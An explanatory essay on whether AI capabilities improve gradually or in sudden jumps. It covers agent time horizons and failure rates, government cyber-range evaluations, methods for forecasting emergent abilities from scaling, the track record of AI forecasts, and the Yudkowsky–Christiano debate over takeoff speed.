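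Horizons are also far shorter on ordinary work than on METR's self-contained tasks. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the horizon on real work at 80% success. Naam put it at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

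### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a human would need for the task. This is the even-odds formula with minutes in place of steps, so the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If Ord is right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about a 50% chance of failing in each hour of human work, while a model with a 40-hour horizon has a 1.7% chance.

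A model with a constant failure rate fitted METR's results for six agents about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. It also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 32% as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or 25% of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

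Across METR's models, though, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while a constant failure rate predicts about three times. Human results differ from the prediction much more. People completed about half the tasks at an hour and a half and still more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord's paper says that a constant rate would leave 6.25% at 12 hours, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the correct figure is 0.4%. Later analysts found that the failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, for AI agents and even more for humans. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, reports that Ord has since dropped the constant-rate assumption for this reason.

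But the failure rate can fall across tasks without the agent becoming less likely to fail as it works, a possibility Ord had already raised in a footnote. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes.

| Length of task | Easy tasks completed | Hard tasks completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
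| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% |

If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, a 45% success rate at one hour would become 20% at two. Here it becomes 36%, because hardly any of the successes at one hour were on hard tasks. METR's tasks do vary like this. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, only about 3% of tasks would have given the same result in all six runs.

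Zhao proves that horizon curves like METR's are compatible with a failure rate that stays constant within each task, and even with one that rises. Repeated runs of the same tasks can help distinguish these possibilities, but only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption on two open reasoning models, using artificial tasks whose steps a computer could check. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A constant failure rate is still a useful rule of thumb for interpreting a horizon, but it is poor evidence of how an agent fails.

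### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The simple formula fails most clearly when an agent can fix its own mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong for good. The task length it has an even chance of finishing rises from 69 steps to 693. If the agent notices every mistake and can keep retrying, it always finishes. With 90% accuracy per step, a 100-step job then takes 111 step attempts on average, while without repairs the agent would almost never complete it.

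Repairs can also create a real threshold, which the simple formula lacks. Suppose the agent notices every mistake but needs 20 extra steps to undo one, and can make new mistakes during those steps. With an error rate of e, each step leads to an average of 20e extra steps. The work therefore grows like Turing's chain of ideas with r = 20e, and each planned step takes an average of 1/(1 − 20e) steps in total. A 100-step job then takes an average of 125 steps at an error rate of 1%, 500 at 4%, and 5,000 at 4.9%. At 5% the average is infinite. A slight improvement in reliability can therefore let an agent finish a job on which it would otherwise keep making and undoing mistakes.

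Kwa and colleagues compared failed runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model. The older model tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while the newer one was much better at adapting to mistakes. But telling a model to check itself isn't always enough. In Sinha's experiments, the Gemma models at first did better when told to recheck their running total, then ran out of room for text and did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the check itself. Deleting old turns worked better because it removed past mistakes from the model's input, but an agent can do this only if it no longer needs the information in those turns.

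An agent also has to notice when something has gone wrong. A program crash is obvious, but a poor choice of research question may go unnoticed for months. Kwa and colleagues found that agents struggled most where they got no clear feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed for them by AI models useful. Developers also find it harder to train models on work without clear feedback, so uncorrected mistakes may be only part of the reason agents do poorly at it.

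### From no break-ins to one in every run

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to break into. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off and faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

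A count of completed break-ins measures a real change in outcome, because an attacker needs the whole break-in to succeed, but it doesn't show how much the underlying skills improved. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a security company's separate tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at many individual tasks. It scored 94% on network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting software flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. If a break-in took 20 steps and a model had an 85% chance of success at each, it would complete the break-in 4% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about two times in three. At 99.5% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time.

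Gaining a single missing skill could produce the same jump. A model that can't do one necessary step will fail the whole task, however good it is at the others. The newer models may have learned to do something that GPT-5.6 Sol could not do at all, and the success counts can't rule this out.

The test conditions also affect an agent's chance of completing an attack. Extra access at the start may remove some of the steps. Without defenders, an agent can try again after a mistake, but on a guarded network the same mistake might set off an alarm and end the attack. Success in every run therefore doesn't mean the models would be equally reliable against a defended company. Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets in its own tests.

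On an easier network with 32 steps, the institute saw a smaller change. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, accuracy per step would have risen from 96.3% to 98.4%. However, ten attempts per version are too few to be sure that the later version was better.

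Records of where the failed attempts stopped would help explain the larger jump. If GPT-5.6 Sol failed at many stages, small errors were probably adding up. If it always got stuck at the same stage, the newer models had probably gained a particular skill.

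## Forecasting jumps in AI from scaling curves and from human evolution

If a jump in performance is only an artefact of the score, a better score should let researchers predict it. In the hurdle example, they could do this by measuring the height of each leap instead of counting cleared hurdles.

A forecast is a stricter test than a chart drawn after a jump, because a researcher who knows where the jump happened can look for a score that makes the change look gradual. But a successful forecast doesn't prove that a threshold is an illusion, since real thresholds, such as the boiling point of water, can be predictable too. A forecast can also fail because the measurements were noisy.

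### Counting very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, looked for progress in models that seemed unable to do a task. Their method, PassUntil, has a model answer the same question repeatedly, with some randomness each time, until it gets one answer right. If the first right answer comes on attempt 20,000, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000, whereas an ordinary test would almost certainly record zero. The researchers gave up on a question after about 100,000 attempts.

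The researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and forecast the largest model's results from those of the smaller ones. They used the formula for compounding errors, in which the success rate is exp(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. They fitted it either to the average over a whole test or to each question separately. For questions that the small models rarely solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

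| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Naming a film from emojis | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the forecast in the first row, which missed by 0.05% of the true value. The other three forecasts from single questions missed by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. This accuracy is still impressive for abilities this weak, but the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the forecasts didn't extrapolate far.

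The formula failed on another set of eight tasks, in which the model had to follow deliberately odd patterns in the prompt. On five of them, success increasingly outpaced the formula as the models got larger. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts, so the researchers couldn't classify the curves.

Errors adding up over several steps can't explain this acceleration. The researchers proved that if every step follows the formula, improvement on the whole task slows relative to the formula, because the hardest step eventually determines the rate of improvement. They suggest instead that a model contains competing circuits for the same task, and that a better one overtakes a worse one as the model grows. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could mislead a forecaster. It assumes that the model always does as well as the better of its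 two methods.

| Parameters | Success with the crude method | Success with the better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 1 billion | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 billion | 9% | 67% |

Someone who measured the two smaller models perfectly would see only the crude method and forecast 9% for the largest. The true figure is 67%, even though both methods improve smoothly and the score is fine-grained. Hu and colleagues found that a two-circuit formula fitted their curves better, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and they didn't look for the circuits inside the models.

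### Fine-tuning small models to find the threshold

PassUntil doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) got round this by fine-tuning models, which means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model rises above chance at a higher loss, and so earlier in development, than a model given only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning examples move this point earlier still.

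They therefore fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, recorded where performance began to rise each time, and extrapolated back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. They assumed that performance stays flat until the loss falls to a critical value, then rises in a straight line, similar to the kink Du and colleagues found.

The researchers tested their formula on saved copies of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted it to the version with 3 billion parameters, which performed at or near chance, and checked it against the versions with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. They then left out the more advanced copies to see how early they could have made the forecast. Models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the jump in ability were enough for MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K,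 while a test of common sense and one of grammar required about half.

An error of 0.1 matters because loss falls slowly in large models. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to LLaMA 2 and a set of hard programming problems. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would appear once the loss fell by another 0.15, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could make the estimated model size two or three times too large or too small. Meta never released a larger LLaMA 2, so nobody could check the forecast.

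The four successes count against the idea that only artefacts of scoring are predictable. Two of the kinks remained under a continuous score, as Du and colleagues had found for MMLU, and the researchers still predicted roughly where they would appear. But they had to know which ability to look for and have examples of it, and they forecast only to models trained with at most about four times as much compute. OpenAI reported forecasts across a thousandfold increase in compute for GPT-4, but on a task where the smaller models had already begun to succeed.

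### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through each step of the scoring, using five families of models and a dozen multiple-choice benchmarks. On a test of school science, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer followed training compute closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. After the probabilities were rescaled so that the available options added up to 100%, the correlation was still that high for only about 40% of the questions. Turning the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the link further.

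Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, but wrongly if it puts all 60% on one of them. A forecaster who knows only how the correct answer's probability will grow can't tell which will happen, and the forecasting errors don't cancel out over many questions.

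The Brier score also depends on the wrong options, so it was hardly any easier to predict, even though it is continuous. This is a problem for the "mirage" argument, because Schaeffer's 2023 paper had used the same score to make jumps disappear. The 2024 paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. This might work, because these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the correct answer. However, they vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer.

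### How many tasks follow a trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 (39%) improved predictably with scale. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, was very noisy, or improved suddenly. Only the sudden improvements are jumps, so a task can be unpredictable without having a threshold.

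The same task could also fall into different categories in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in a second that used some of the same training data. The first study used fewer answer options, and the models' designs also differed. BoolQ, a reading test, showed a trend in the first study, but the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss to show it.

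Training small models poorly can also hide a trend. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many different settings, such as how fast the parameters change. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't find a usable scaling law for the loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would therefore need about 16 random tries with the smaller model to be as likely to get a near-best result as with four tries of the larger one. Anyone who gives both sizes the same few tries will tend to underestimate the small models and overestimate how much performance improves with size.

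### The newest methods

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces a chosen formula with NeuNeu, a small neural network that learned from 144 training runs how scores tend to develop. NeuNeu takes data from the first 20% of a new run, including how well the model predicts each of 256,000 words of text, and forecasts the rest. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. NeuNeu also worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although it had learned only from models with up to 1 billion.

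These errors are small partly because many of the scores hardly moved. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the earlier runs would miss by 3.9 points, and NeuNeu missed by 2.0. The low average error doesn't show that NeuNeu would predict a sudden rise. NeuNeu also forecasts the rest of a run that has already started, while the dispute over emergence is mostly about larger models that nobody has trained yet.

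*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) still uses a formula, but a much more flexible one. The formula covers model size, data, training steps, computation per answer and various settings at once, and the paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than with other formulas. A flexible formula can follow a bend in the curve, but only if the data show some sign of it. If every small model scores at chance, many different bends fit the data equally well.

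Changes inside a model might hint at a coming jump in ability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describes cases in which attention patterns for grammar, or circuits for recalling facts, formed before performance improved. But researchers usually find these signs only after training, as with grokking. Nobody has yet shown that one widely studied measure, which tracks how complex a network's solution is, can predict a transition.

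Researchers have extrapolated further when forecasting a different kind of surprise, behaviour too rare to appear in testing. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a thousand tests will probably miss it, but it will almost certainly happen within ten million requests. Barez and colleagues report that researchers measured how the highest probabilities in a sample grow with its size, and used this to estimate such risks for a thousand times as many requests as they tested. These forecasts are for more requests to the same model.

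### What forecasters got wrong

Public forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events. AI experts came closer but also expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

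| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems with known answers) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

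A forecaster can miss by misjudging the pace of steady progress or by failing to foresee a break in the trend, so these misses alone don't show that AI jumped. Todd also expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, which implies that the odds of solving a problem would roughly triple every year. The score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September, a more than twentyfold increase in the odds in about nine months. Even if Todd had known the 40% score, his assumed pace would have predicted only about 59% by September.

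Todd also cites the pace of progress, which had sped up in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought too much in percentage points. On a steady exponential curve, a score takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. Scores measured this far apart can't rule out a leap between two models, but forecasters could already have extended the faster trend.

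Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a very fast takeoff. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% on a software-repair benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

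Unsolved mathematics is a better candidate for a missed threshold. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. By October, according to him, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, but the gap turned out to be narrow. So he was partly wrong about what the ability required, and a more precise benchmark score wouldn't have corrected that.

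### From ape to human

People who expect AI to make a sudden leap often cite human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago. Since then, the brain in the human line has roughly tripled in size while keeping much the same basic design, and humans have built cities and rockets. Natural selection is slow and was not directed at intelligence, so it should have stalled if each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the one before. Yudkowsky concluded that modest improvements to a mind can bring vast gains in ability. An AI might therefore pass quickly through the human range, especially if it used each gain to improve itself.

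Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution wasn't selecting them for it. Suppose breeders choose horses for pulling ploughs for a century and then start choosing them for racing. Speed would probably improve quickly at first, because breeders wouldn't have made the easy improvements yet. Similarly, a few simple changes might have made an ape much better at science, but natural selection didn't favor those changes. Christiano thought humans had a much smaller advantage at the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve to do.

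AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change made a model far more useful, someone would probably have made it already. Christiano therefore expected a slightly weaker AI to transform the economy before any extremely powerful AI existed.

For the ape comparison to predict a leap in AI, four things have to be true:

- the biological change was small;
- that change produced most of the difference in ability;
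- the ability didn't grow quickly merely because selection had neglected it before;
- AI developers can overlook large, easy gains as evolution did.

### Later exchanges

The two men debated the question again in 2021, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the conversations. Yudkowsky doubted that developers search so thoroughly. He expected them to miss important changes until somebody found one by chance, and he didn't expect AI to transform the economy before it became dangerous.

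Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet, because both their views allowed for fast progress in the near term. They did differ on how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky's view, but only by a factor of about two, and both had thought it unlikely. As with FrontierMath, a faster pace of progress would explain the result without any leap.

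Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), attributed the human leap to social learning, which let knowledge build up over generations instead of being lost when each animal died. Pope argued that this was a huge gain evolution had left unused, and that AI has no similar gain available because developers already use most of their computing power on the learning itself and little on searching for a better learner.

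### Which premises hold up

The biological change does look modest, since humans have only two to three times as many cortical neurons as other great apes, but it is less clear that this change produced most of the difference in ability. People had brains of about the modern size by 300,000 years ago, but they began farming only about 12,000 years ago, and nearly all technology is more recent than that. Knowledge and population grew enormously over this period without similar growth in brain size. The larger brain was probably necessary to start the process, so there may still have been a threshold, but a rocket engineer's advantage over a chimpanzee also reflects the accumulated work of billions of people.

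Christiano's claim about selection is plausible for chimpanzees but harder to judge for human ancestors. Human ancestors were making stone tools at least 2.6 million years ago, and most of their brain growth came later. Selection may therefore have favored toolmaking and teaching during much of the period that Yudkowsky describes. If so, Christiano's claim is a better explanation for chimpanzees' lack of technology than for the speed with which humans gained it.

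His claim about developers is true of companies but less so of a single training run. A language model learns to predict the next token, which nobody wants for its own sake, and many of its abilities are by-products, as technology was a by-product of evolution. By-products can appear at unexpected points, which fits the 28 irregular tasks that Lourie and colleagues counted. Christiano allowed for this, writing that what is being improved can shift suddenly within one training process, but that this doesn't happen to the field as a whole. Companies test their models constantly and train them on whatever customers will pay for.

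Progress across the field has fit Christiano's picture fairly well so far. METR's time horizons have grown through many intermediate models, though the growth has sped up, and AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars from systems that still failed at much ordinary work. Christiano also proposed a definite test: in a gradual takeoff, world output would double within four years before it first doubles within one. Neither doubling has happened, and Todd notes that AI has had no large effect on output or employment yet, so the test is still open.

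Yudkowsky's best recent evidence comes from mathematics. He had long argued that the distance between an average person and a genius is small compared with the distance between an ape and a person, so an AI might go from average to genius quickly. Olympiad gold and OpenAI's announcement of a solution to a Millennium Prize problem were 14 months apart. But the models in between each did somewhat better than the last, as Christiano would expect. Yudkowsky would have a clearer case if developers tried hard for years to improve an ability without success, and then a single new model or method raised it from almost nothing to beyond the best humans.
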